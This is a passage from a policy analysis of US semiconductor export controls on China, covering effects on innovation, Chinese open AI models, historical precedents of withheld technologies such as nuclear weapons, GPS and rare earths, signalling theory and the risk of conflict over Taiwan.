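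The entire fall in patenting came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Patenting did not fall among other firms, and by one measure it rose. The top tenth of innovators in each industry were also less affected. The controls therefore seem to have done most harm by breaking up research partnerships, which matters less for a company like Huawei that already has a huge research programme.

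Cao and colleagues also looked at unlisted Chinese firms in related fields. Those whose research built on the listed firms' technologies patented less, while those whose research the listed firms' fields relied on patented more, probably because demand for domestic inputs had grown. That matches what happened to toolmakers after 2022, when chip factories began looking for Chinese machines.

Patents are an imperfect measure. A company that has lost its foreign customers has less reason to file abroad, and one that fears further sanctions may keep its inventions secret. More patents also don't necessarily make an industry stronger. Han, Jiang and Mei, who study how much US and Chinese technologies depend on each other, conclude that decoupling increases patents but not profits.

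### American research

Lost Chinese sales could also slow American research. Crosignani and colleagues found that share prices of affected suppliers fell by an average of 2.5 percent within 20 trading days of a listing, a total loss of about $130 billion across 156 companies. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their workforce by 6.6 percent compared with similar firms, and they did not replace the lost Chinese customers within three years. But they did not significantly cut their capital spending.

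CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared research spending at 30 large chip companies from the United States and allied countries in the two years before and the two years after each control. It used the companies' earnings calls to identify which ones the controls had affected. After the United States added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019, affected and unaffected companies both raised research spending by about 30 percent. After the October 2022 rules, the affected companies raised theirs by 68 percent and the others by 27 percent.

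CSIS points out that the companies that sold advanced AI chips to China also profited most from the AI boom elsewhere, so the evidence doesn't show that export controls are good for research. The sample may also leave out companies that had done badly, because it was drawn from a leading stock index as it stood in September 2024, near the end of the period.

These findings are compatible. Controls hurt the companies that lose customers, but the AI boom let the main American chip suppliers more than replace the lost sales. Long's much gloomier estimates assume a complete break in the chip trade, and they may become more relevant if demand for AI chips weakens while the Chinese market stays closed.

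### Has scarcity made Chinese models more open?

Chinese developers have become known for efficient models whose weights anyone can download. A popular explanation is that chip controls forced them to take this approach, because a company that can't buy enough chips has to use each one efficiently and let other people run its models.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted "forks" of language-model projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer makes in order to change it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per Chinese project and 0.012 per American one. The difference was largest around controls that directly limited access to advanced chips.

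This shows that Chinese developers made more use of open projects, but not why companies published their models. The timing is also hard to interpret because policy events often fall close to big product launches. OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rules, and DeepSeek released its R1 model about a week after the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule. Comparing the two countries removes the effect of launches that drew equal interest in both, but R1 probably drew more in China. Jin and colleagues describe the result as an association.

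China also promoted openness before the chip controls. Its Internet Plus strategy of 2015 encouraged open collaboration, and the five-year plan that began in 2021 promoted open-source communities. Chinese officials did link openness to self-reliance, since nobody abroad can withdraw a model that a company runs on its own machines. Huawei had already faced this problem with its phones, when American restrictions cut it off from parts of Google's Android system. It then developed OpenHarmony, an open operating system that other companies could build on.

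Companies also have ordinary business reasons to release open models. A company that is behind the market leader can attract developers by giving its model away, and those developers improve it and build products around it. Meta published its Llama models while it had plenty of Nvidia chips, so a company doesn't have to be short of chips to do this. Alibaba released over 100 open models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, and its large cloud business can earn money when customers run those models on its servers.

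The link between scarcity and efficiency is more convincing. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers put relatively more effort into compressing models, running them cheaply and adapting them with less compute. DeepSeek, for example, had to work around the limits of the H800 when it trained V3 and R1. But everyone has an interest in cheaper AI. Jin and colleagues cite the Stanford AI Index, which found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Chinese companies contributed to that fall, but so did American companies that could buy all the chips they could afford.

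If a shortage of chips is the main reason Chinese companies release their models openly, they will probably stop releasing their best ones once they have enough chips to serve their own users. Companies with a cloud business like Alibaba's would have less reason to stop than Moonshot, which sells subscriptions.

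## What happened when other strategic technologies were withheld?

The effects of the chip controls are hard to judge, partly because the controls are only four years old. Governments have withheld other technologies for much longer, and in many of those cases the buyers have already finished developing a substitute, found another supplier or given up.

### Britain's bomb

Britain and the United States merged their atomic bomb projects during the Second World War, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after the defeat of Japan. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear information with other countries, including allies. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952.

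British ministers authorised a reactor to produce plutonium in December 1945, eight months before the American ban became law, according to the British Academy's *Chronology*. An official fact sheet, UK Government's *The History of the UK's Nuclear Weapons Programme*, makes the ban look like the cause of the British decision by listing it first. But the government's own historians say in UK Government's *What's the Context* (2022) that the formal decision of January 1947 confirmed what many people had assumed since Hiroshima.

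The American ban probably made Britain's bomb programme harder to stop. In October 1946 the ministers for finance and trade objected that Britain could not afford £30–40 million for a single uranium enrichment plant. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, replied that Britain had to have a bomb with a Union Jack on top of it, and he won. If American help had been on offer, the objectors would have had a much better case.

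American officials also hoped their nuclear monopoly would give them leverage over the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union, helped by spies such as Klaus Fuchs, tested a bomb in August 1949. The ban delayed Britain, an American ally, for longer, and the British did not test a bomb until 1952.

Britain's own atomic bomb was soon out of date. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb less than a month after the first British atomic test, and Britain did not explode one in the megaton range until November 1957. Two weeks before that explosion, President Eisenhower agreed to seek a change in the law, and Congress restored cooperation in 1958. Britain's progress may have helped bring this about, though the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 also gave Washington a reason to want stronger allies. Britain then became dependent on the United States again. It cancelled its own long-range rocket in 1960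 and bought American Polaris missiles in 1963, after its defence minister had told colleagues that Britain could not afford to develop a fallback.

### Satellite navigation

The United States kept control of GPS, its military satellite navigation system, but never cut Europe off from it. Until May 2000, it deliberately made the free civilian signal less accurate, so that positions could be wrong by about 100 metres.

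Washington also made a series of promises about civilian access to GPS. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised civilians free use of the system. In 1994 the United States told the UN's aviation agency that it would give at least six years' notice before withdrawing the signal. In 1996 it promised to stop blurring the signal, and it did so in 2000. In 2007 it announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to blur the signal. This was the most convincing pledge because a later president could not reverse it with an order. The American military could still jam GPS in a war zone, however.

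Europe went ahead with its own satellite navigation system. The European Commission's *Galileo* (1999) reported that the United States would not share control of GPS, mainly for military reasons. It warned that if Washington later raised charges, Europe might be unable to develop an alternative quickly. The same reasoning applies in the build-or-import game, where a buyer has to start building while supply is still good.

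But Europe had other motives. The Commission wanted a share of a market that it thought could be worth €40 billion by 2005. The European Space Agency's *Why Europe needs Galileo* compares the decision to those that created the Ariane rocket and Airbus. Inside GNSS's *Inside Galileo* traces European interest in an independent system back to the 1980s. Even a completely reliable American promise about GPS might therefore not have stopped the project. Some doubts about GPS also concerned its cost rather than American hostility. Aviation Today (2002) called the system's future uncertain, despite official assurances, because it was expensive to run.

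The Commission expected Galileo to cost between €2.2 billion and €2.9 billion. ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget* reports an auditors' figure of $11 billion up to 2020, which may cover more years of operation than the first estimate. Galileo was due to open in 2008, but its first services began in December 2016. Nobody was blocking Europe's access to parts. The European Court of Auditors blamed inadequate management in *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009). Europe could tolerate the delay because GPS kept working.

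China approved its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, in 1994, two years before the incident that Chinese accounts often cite as its origin. In 1996, the military is said to have lost track of missiles fired near Taiwan because of a GPS disruption. That incident may have added urgency. China also joined Europe's Galileo project in 2003, but was then shut out of much of the work and continued developing BeiDou alone. BeiDou covered the Asia-Pacific region by the end of 2012 and the whole world in 2020.

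### Satellites, supercomputers and encryption

In March 1999 the United States began to regulate commercial satellite exports as arms exports, after a congressional inquiry accused American companies of helping China improve its rockets. This made it almost impossible to launch a satellite with American parts from China. A European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, responded by offering satellites that it described as free of controlled American parts. A Chinese rocket launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, in 2007.

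Here the restriction clearly caused the redesign, because there was little other reason to avoid American components. But the substitute came from an established European company, so China did not have to build one. It was also less free of American parts than advertised. In 2013 an American supplier, Aeroflex, paid a penalty for selling controlled parts without the proper licences, and some of those parts had gone into these satellites.

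The US restriction on supercomputer exports to China is often cited as a control that backfired. In February 2015 the Commerce Department restricted exports to four Chinese supercomputing institutions, which stopped Intel from supplying processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. In June 2016 a new Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with processors designed in China. It was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the standard ranking test.

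Sixteen months is too short to design a processor and build a machine with about 41,000 of them, and an earlier chip from the same family had powered a Chinese supercomputer in 2011, so the denial can't have started the work. Tianhe-2 is a better test of the denial's effect. Its upgrade had to wait for Chinese accelerators to replace the Intel parts, and the upgraded machine entered the world rankings in June 2018, about three years late. TaihuLight did worse than the old Tianhe-2 on a second benchmark, which depends more on moving data than on arithmetic.

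Encryption was the easiest of these technologies to replace. For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export encryption software only with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days with spare computers. The methods behind stronger encryption were already public, and that year an Australian programmer released a free library, SSLeay, that grew into OpenSSL, now one of the most widely used encryption tools on the internet. By 1999 developers outside the United States had produced over 800 encryption products, and in January 2000 the US government dropped most of the restrictions. Many websites still accepted the weak export keys in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit them against users, including Americans.

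| Withheld item and buyer | Start of work on a substitute | Restriction | Substitute ready | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons information (Britain) | Wartime; reactor authorised in December 1945 | August 1946 | October 1952 | £30–40 million estimated for one plant |
| Control of GPS (Europe) | Studies in the 1980s | No cutoff; blurred signal until 2000 | December 2016 | About $11 billion |
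| Control of GPS (China) | 1994 | As above | 2012 in Asia, 2020 worldwide | No reliable figure |
| Satellites with American parts (China) | European industry already existed | March 1999 | 2007 at the latest | Unknown |
| Intel processors (four Chinese institutions) | Chip family in use by 2011 | February 2015 | 2016 (new machine), 2018 (upgrade) | About $270 million for the new machine |
| Strong encryption (foreign buyers) | Methods public since the 1970s | Until January 2000 | Mid-1990s | Very little |

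In every row, some of the work or knowledge came before the restriction. Counting from the date of the restriction therefore makes substitution look faster than it was and overstates how much the restriction caused it.

These cases are also famous because somebody built a substitute. Almost every country depends on satellite navigation that another government controls, and very few have built a global system of their own. The exceptions can show that substitution is possible and how it happens, but not how often withholding a technology provokes it.

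### The programmes that never started

Nuclear weapons since the 1970s provide the best evidence that denying technology can slow a country down. After India used a civilian reactor to make the plutonium for its 1974 test, the main exporting states formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales of sensitive equipment. American pressure also led France to drop sales of plutonium-separation plants to South Korea and Pakistan. Pakistan switched to enriching uranium, using stolen European designs, and tested a bomb in 1998, 26 years after its programme began. Britain had taken six years, but the controls explain only part of the difference, because Pakistan could probably have built a bomb in the 1980s and its industry was far weaker than Britain's.

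*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that the poor record of sanctions against active nuclear weapons programmes is misleading, because it leaves out the governments that the threat of sanctions deterred. Since the late 1970s, American law has made that threat credible, so governments that depend on the United States for trade or protection don't start programmes. The ones that start anyway are mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, and sanctions rarely stop them.

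Suppose 20 governments want nuclear weapons, and the threat of sanctions deters 12 from starting a programme. The other eight go ahead, the United States imposes sanctions on them all, and one gives up. Counting only the sanctions that were imposed gives a success rate of one in eight, or about 13 percent. But the policy prevented or ended 13 of 20 programmes, or 65 percent.

Miller tested the argument with data on countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen states began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014) quotes Miller on how India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia all moved towards a bomb after China's test in 1964. American efforts helped to stop all of them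 except India.

Threats of sanctions can sometimes end a nuclear weapons programme that is already running. Miller's *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* concludes from the cases of Taiwan and Pakistan that this happens when the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. Selling civilian nuclear technology can make the threat stronger. Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that states with nuclear power stations are easier to monitor, have more to lose from sanctions, and are no more likely than others to seek the bomb.

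A decline in new programmes could have other causes, though. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), in *ISSF Roundtable XI-9*, reviewed Miller's later book on the subject and broadly accepted that sanctions had worked. But one reviewer, Julia Macdonald, pointed out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group appeared at about the same time, which makes its effect hard to separate from that of sanctions. Another, Andrew Coe, thought Miller had neglected the Soviet Union. In his view, the policy lasted because the Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States, helped to enforce it, as neither superpower wanted the other's friends to have the bomb.

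The argument can also make any failure look like a hidden success. Miller avoids this with a testable prediction that dependent states would stop starting programmes after the late 1970s, while isolated ones would carry on. Defenders of the chip controls would need a similar prediction to use the argument.

The chip controls would also need a similar threat. The nuclear sanctions punish a state for starting a weapons programme, so a state can avoid them by not starting. The chip controls apply to China whether or not it builds its own chips, so it gains nothing by holding back. They may still make chipmaking harder, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did with nuclear technology, but they can't deter it in Miller's sense.

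Even when a threat is conditional, states must believe that the pressure will end if they comply. The American think tank CNAS (2019) notes that harsh sanctions on Iraq stayed in place after the country had dismantled its weapons programmes.

### Rare earths

Case histories rarely show what would have happened without the restriction. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of whether withholding an input changes what people research. It examines rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in small amounts in magnets, batteries, catalysts and many other products. China mined 98 percent of the world's supply in 2009. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72 percent, and prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their previous level. China removed the quotas in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade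 Organization.

Alfaro and colleagues compared industries that relied heavily on these metals with industries that relied on them less, before and after 2010. They calculated how much of five rare earths each industry used, including through its suppliers, and gave more weight to metals that are hard to replace. They also collected about 30,000 rare-earth patents and used a language model to pick out those that helped manufacturers use less of the metals or none. The comparison allowed for each industry's overall patenting, subsidies and demand.

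Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average produced 7.4 percent more of these patents after the restrictions. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points faster each year. Neither effect appeared inside China, where the metals remained plentiful. The increase in patents faded after 2015, which suggests the shortage caused it, rather than the general growth of electric cars and wind turbines. For the United States alone, the effect on export growth was small and not statistically significant, except when measured against the same industries in China.

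Alfaro and colleagues then built a model of world trade to estimate what this research was worth. With technology held fixed, the restrictions would have cost other economies between 0.041 and 0.076 percent of GDP. When companies could adapt, the loss fell to between 0.013 and 0.029 percent, about a third as much, and China's gain fell from about 0.15 to 0.056 percent.

This is strong evidence that withholding an input redirects research, but it doesn't show that total research increased, because the comparison is between industries. Some of the new work probably replaced other work. The model's estimates support this, since they imply that innovators hinder each other, perhaps because researchers are scarce.

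The research also didn't end the dependence on China. Companies learned to use less of the metals, but new mines opened slowly. The main American mine reopened, went bankrupt and started again only in 2018. China still does about 90 percent of the processing, and in April 2025 it was able to restrict exports again.

The closest parallel in AI is Chinese developers' efforts to get more out of each chip, but chips differ from rare earths in two important ways. Rare earths are a tiny part of most products' cost, so a manufacturer could pay ten times the price while its engineers looked for a way around the shortage. Chips are usually an AI developer's biggest expense, and offering more money doesn't make an unlicensed sale legal. AI researchers also need chips to run experiments, whereas a car company can redesign a motor without a large stock of rare earths. A chip shortage therefore gives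 Chinese developers a stronger reason to innovate but also makes it harder for them to do so.

### Where AI chips and AI models fall

Five features seem to explain most of the difference in how quickly substitutes for withheld technologies appeared. They come from only a few cases, so they are better treated as questions to ask about a technology than as rules.

| Feature | Quick substitution is likelier if | AI chips | AI models |
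|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the technology | It is information or software | Needs factories and rare machines | A file, or a training run on chips |
| Buyer's knowledge | The buyer already knows most of it | Strong in design, weak in manufacturing | Strong |
| Other suppliers | Several can sell it | Very few for the best chips | Several, some giving models away |
| Pace of improvement | The original stands still | Fast | Fast |
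| Value of a worse version | It does most of the job | Useful, but needs more chips and power | High for ordinary work, low in a contest with a better model |

On the first three features, chips seem closer to nuclear material than to encryption, while models seem closer to encryption. The fourth feature makes both harder to replace fully. Britain spent six years copying a weapon, and the United States surpassed it within a month of Britain's success. A follower in AI faces a similar problem every year.

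Chris McGuire, who helped design the chip controls in the Biden White House, told Mallaby in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* that Huawei's best AI chip was about five times worse than Nvidia's and would be 17 times worse in two years. If so, Huawei would need to make 3.4 times as many chips per Nvidia chip as it does now to keep the gap in total computing power from growing. McGuire has a reason to think the controls are working, but he based his projection on Huawei's own plans.

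Huawei's phones show how much the fifth feature matters. American restrictions badly damaged its phone business in 2020, but the business recovered using a weaker Chinese-made chip, partly by having phones send photographs to a data centre for improvement, which customers accepted. McGuire argues that AI chips are a harder case because they are much larger, so more of them fail in production, and because a data centre needs so many.

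Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity* that the cost of training a leading AI model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a government that spends two years preparing to match the best model would face a bill 4 to 12 times as large as when it began. This favours the restricting side only when the buyer needs the best model available, because a buyer satisfied with today's best can usually wait for an open-weight model of similar quality.

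The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, which was too short to show whether foreign buyers would switch to substitutes. Under a longer restriction, they would probably move to other suppliers for everyday uses within months, as happened with encryption. Waiting for a substitute would do much more harm in cyber defence, where a slightly older model can miss flaws that an attacker's newer model finds.

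## What does a rival government learn from export controls?

A rival decides whether to build substitutes partly by guessing what the other side will restrict next, and each new export control gives it more evidence for that guess. Beijing has also used American controls to judge what Washington wants from China in general. It can't rely on Washington's word, because a hostile government would also claim to have limited aims.

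Theorists of international relations therefore look for actions that a government with other intentions would have avoided. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for leaders to make a threat or promise believable. They can sink costs by doing something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by committing in public, so that voters will punish them if they back down. Slantchev argues that military moves do both.

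A chip control doesn't sink costs or tie hands very well, which are Fearon's two ways of making a signal credible. The United States gives up sales, but chip companies bear most of that cost, and during the AI boom they could sell the same chips to other customers. The losses also build up over time, like the "instalment costs" that Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds to Fearon's two. In Quek's experiments, such costs could make a signal more credible when they were high, but for AI chips they have probably been low.

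Even a costly control would show only that Washington is determined to keep chips from China, and Washington could have very different reasons for doing so. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the American government is "narrow" and wants only to hold back China's armed forces, and a 50 percent chance that it is "broad" and wants to hold back the whole economy. A broad government would certainly restrict advanced AI chips, and a narrow one would do so 80 percent of the time. If Washington then restricts the chips, Beijing should raise its estimate that the government is broad only from 50 to 56 percent.

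Suppose Washington then leaves ordinary commercial chips unrestricted. Suppose also that a government with narrow aims would do this 90 percent of the time, and one with broad aims 30 percent of the time. Beijing's estimate of the chance that Washington's aims are broad should fall to 29 percent. In this example, Beijing learns more from what Washington leaves unrestricted than from what it restricts. But if Beijing had started out 90 percent sure that the aims were broad, it would still be 79 percent sure after both steps.

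In the 1970s the political scientist Robert Jervis described two models in which firmness has opposite effects. In his deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and holds back only if it thinks the other side is strong and determined, so concessions encourage it. In his spiral model, both sides mainly want security, but each mistakes the other's precautions for hostility and responds with more of its own. A government that mistakes a spiral for deterrence makes the conflict worse. China's response to the chip controls doesn't show which model applies, because an ambitious state and a frightened one would both build their own chips.

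### What American officials said

Three weeks before the October 2022 rules, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the American aim in broad terms (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies*). He said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. He also called leadership in biotechnology and clean energy a national security imperative, and said the controls on Russia showed that such measures could impose costs on adversaries.

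The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rules, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), justifies them more narrowly, citing China's use of advanced chips for weapons of mass destruction, military planning, autonomous weapons and human rights abuses. But the rules also covered tools for making flash memory with 128 or more layers, a type of chip that ordinary phones and laptops use. License applications for Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while those for foreign-owned factories in China got case-by-case review. Washington may have thought Chinese companies more likely to supply the army, or it may have wanted to hold those companies back.

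By April 2023 officials were stressing restraint. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) said the United States was protecting its most important technologies with "a small yard and high fence". He denied that this was a "technology blockade" and said the controls would stay focused on technology that could tilt the military balance.

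Sullivan later tried to reconcile the two speeches in an interview with The Wire China, *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*. He said a large lead in compute would help the United States keep its lead in AI, particularly for national security, while China could still buy many kinds of chips for games and electronics. He added that the small yard was partly meant to tell Beijing that Washington could escalate but was choosing not to.

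The two speeches are compatible, but they don't rule out the broad reading. AI is useful almost everywhere, so restricting even a short list of chips can hold back hospitals and car factories as well as the army. Washington also expanded the controls, adding more chips, more companies and, for a few months, a worldwide licensing scheme.

The Trump administration's language fits the narrow reading even less well. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) quotes the administration's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Commey notes that the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for stricter enforcement of compute controls and wider coverage of chipmaking equipment, while promoting American AI exports to allies.

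### How Beijing reads it

In March 2023 President Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. *Xi accuses Biden of a ‘containment’ strategy that poses ‘unprecedented, severe challenges’* (McDonald, 2023) described this as an accusation that Washington was trying to hold back China's development, which is the broad reading.

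Xi also had a domestic reason to say it. Bangkok Post's *Xi decries US-led 'suppression' of China* reports that he was speaking to industry leaders and urging private companies to innovate and become more self-reliant. A leader who wants companies to put up with worse domestic suppliers benefits from a foreign threat, so the speech is imperfect evidence of what Xi privately believed. But Chinese policy since then has been consistent with what he said.

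Beijing's fears probably didn't begin with the chip rules. China Leadership Monitor notes that Xi's report to the Communist Party congress in October 2022 was the first to give national security its own section. The Party spends months preparing these reports, so rules that Washington issued the same month can't explain the change. This matches the case in the example above where Beijing starts out 90 percent sure.

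Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, reports that some Chinese observers think Washington seeks negotiations and safety rules when its lead is small and turns to pressure when its lead is large. People who believe this take both new controls and offers to talk as attempts to hold China back, so almost anything the United States does will confirm their view.

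The United States and China held their only official AI dialogue before 2026 in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans focused on misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese focused on American restrictions. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese analysts doubt safety proposals can be sincere while Washington keeps tightening chip controls. They also worry that foreigners testing Chinese models could use the opportunity to spy.

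### Exemptions and reversals

Since 2025 Washington has also loosened several controls, including those on Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips. It lifted limits on chip-design software in July 2025 (Pham and Scholten, *The Chain of Peace*, 2026). Its decision to take a 25 percent share of chip sales to China is hard to reconcile with the original explanation that the chips would make China's army more dangerous, because the payment doesn't reduce that danger.

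Selling chips to China may not reassure Beijing about American intentions. A concession is reassuring only if a hostile government would refuse to make it, and even a hostile government could have reasons to sell chips. The sales earn money, and some of their American supporters openly say they will keep China dependent. Beijing could therefore accept the H200 offer as genuine and still conclude nothing about American goodwill.

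Bargaining over controls changes what a rival learns from them. After Washington suspended its extension of the Entity List to affiliates in exchange for a pause in China's rare-earth controls, Beijing could reasonably conclude that a strong enough counter-threat wins concessions. Sullivan told The Wire China that Washington had encouraged this conclusion by repeatedly describing rare earths as a fatal American weakness. He was criticising his successors, but he admitted that his own administration had been too slow to find other supplies.

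A president who can lift a control with a new rule can restore it with another, so neither the threat nor the promise binds him. If Congress wrote chip controls into law, the threat would be more believable, but a president would find it harder to promise that the controls will end. Geopolitechs finds the same worry about promises in China, where many observers expect Congress or a later president to undo any agreement on AI.

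### China's controls on minerals

China answered the American controls with controls of its own, mainly on minerals that it dominates.

| Date | Chinese step | Background |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Requires licences to export gallium and germanium, used in chips | Japan and the Netherlands had joined the controls on chipmaking tools |
| December 2024 | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Washington had announced new chip controls a day earlier |
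| April 2025 | Requires licences for seven rare earths | President Trump had announced high tariffs |
| October 2025 | Extends its rules to some foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | Washington had extended the Entity List to affiliates |
| November 2025 | Pauses the October rules | Washington suspended the affiliates rule |

China's early steps did limited harm. New Lines Institute also mentions Chinese restrictions in May 2023 on chips from the American company Micron and obstacles to mergers of American chip firms. Sullivan called the gallium and germanium controls "quite manageable" and thinks Beijing held back because the United States had shown restraint by keeping its own controls to a "small yard". He thinks the 145 percent American tariffs of 2025 removed that reason for caution. China may also have needed time to set up its licensing system, so its mild response in 2023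 is weak evidence that the small yard worked.

China's 2025 controls had much more effect. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* predicted that costs would rise as electric-car and other factories stopped production. The October rules, which applied to goods made outside China, resembled the American foreign direct product rule. They led Washington to suspend the affiliates rule, but it kept its main controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools.

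China has also used mineral controls for other purposes. It restricted rare-earth exports to Japan after Japan's prime minister said in November 2025 that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's existence. Governments that depend on Chinese minerals now have a strong reason to find other suppliers, just as Chinese companies have a strong reason to find alternatives to American chips. As those governments succeed, China's leverage will shrink.

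Liu and Lee (2026), in *Strategic Stalemates*, doubt that export controls will work for long in the AI race, because the controls often unintentionally strengthen Chinese research and self-reliance. The growth of China's toolmakers supports the claim about self-reliance, but it doesn't show that China will catch up. Liu and Lee also argue that commercial or dual-use chips and AI models don't qualify for the security exception in the main agreement on trade in goods, which lets governments break the agreement's rules to protect essential security interests.

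If this argument is right, many American controls could violate trade law. China has filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO), but a ruling would probably change little. The WTO has lacked enough judges to hear appeals since 2019, so the United States could appeal and leave the case unresolved. The argument also applies to China's own controls on gallium and rare earths, which have many commercial uses too.

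### Can losing trade lead to war?

Retaliation with minerals does damage, but some scholars fear that a state facing the loss of vital imports will go to war. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that the choice between war and peace depends more on the trade a state expects in future than on the trade it has now. Even a state that relies heavily on others has a reason to keep the peace if it expects trade to continue, but it may fight while it is still strong if it expects a cutoff.

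In Copeland's example, a state with a national income of 100 raises it to 110 by trading. It specialises in what it sells, so its income would drop to 85 if its partner later cut it off. If p is the chance that trade continues, the state's expected income from peace is 110p + 85(1 − p). If war would leave it with 95 on average, peace is worth less than war when p is below 0.4. The state's income is 110 today whether p is 0.9 or 0.3, so observers can't tell from its present trade whether it will choose peace or war.

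Japan in 1941 is Copeland's most detailed case. After Japanese troops entered southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets on 26 July and in effect cut off its oil. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that Japan expected its fuel oil to run out in two years. In return for restoring supplies, the United States demanded that Japan leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw from China and Indochina. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

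Copeland treats the embargo as a deliberate choice rather than a blunder. In his reply to three reviews of his book (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*), he argues that Japan would have attacked either the Soviet Union or southwards, and that a deal restoring its oil would have freed it to attack the Soviet Union, which was already fighting Germany. In his account, Roosevelt therefore kept the sanctions, knowing that they would draw Japan south. Lehmann (2009) also thinks the embargo was deliberate, and traces it to American policy since soon after the First World War.

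Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, asked why Japan waited until after the embargo to attack if expectations were what mattered. He also pointed out that, by Copeland's own account, Japan would have gone to war with someone anyway. Copeland replied that states try diplomacy first, and that Japan made three attempts before giving up in late November. He added that he was explaining why Japan attacked the United States, not why it went to war at all. That answer is reasonable, but it means the embargo changed Japan's target more than the chance of war.

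Shea also noted that a state can recover from a cutoff by producing more for itself, which in the example would take it from 85 back to 100. Copeland replied that its rivals might have grown to 120 or 130 by then. How far the state falls behind depends on how quickly it can replace what it lost, which in China's case depends on how quickly its chip industry develops.

Benjamin Fordham, the most critical reviewer, complained that Copeland studied only crises, wars and the periods leading up to them, which makes it hard to tell how often governments expected to lose trade and kept the peace anyway. Fordham also thought Copeland neglected domestic politics. By 1941 political pressure and assassinations had left Japan with leaders so uncompromising that they chose a war many of them expected to lose.

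Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, add that such theories don't explain where expectations about trade come from. This is a serious weakness for predicting Chinese behaviour, because outsiders can easily observe a control but not what China's leaders expect to follow it.

### Chips and Taiwan

*Silicon Hegemon*, from the Baker Institute, reports that Taiwan makes 60 percent of the world's chips and over 90 percent of the most advanced ones. China claims the island, which is one reason to compare the chip controls with the 1941 oil embargo on Japan. The controls cover a small part of China's trade, though, while the embargo threatened Japan's whole economy and its navy. Sullivan pointed out in April 2023 that trade between the United States and China had just set a record. By Copeland's reasoning, the controls are dangerous mainly if Beijing expects them to spread to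 much more of that trade.

China also couldn't capture a chip industry the way Japan captured oil fields. Pham and Scholten explain that Taiwan's factories need Dutch lithography machines, German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals. ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) likewise argues that the chip industry is a weak incentive to invade.

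China might still care less about destroying those factories if it can no longer buy their best products. Pham and Scholten argue that dependence on foreign suppliers helps to deter China from attacking, and that controls weaken this deterrent by pushing China to replace those suppliers. Their argument is strongest for products China can still buy. ASML has never been allowed to sell China its most advanced machines, so China can't be deterred by the threat of losing them, but if it attacked it would lose access to older machines, spare parts and ordinary chips.

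They also assume that the risk of war is spread fairly evenly over the coming years. They accept that if war is most likely soon, a technological edge now might be worth more than China's continued dependence.

The Cairo Review imagines Beijing acting against Taiwan because American companies, using chips made there, are close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. China would then achieve its aim if the factories stopped supplying the United States, whether or not they still worked. This scenario is speculative and assumes Beijing believes that the first country to build AGI will gain a decisive advantage.

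### Does Beijing think it is racing to superintelligence?

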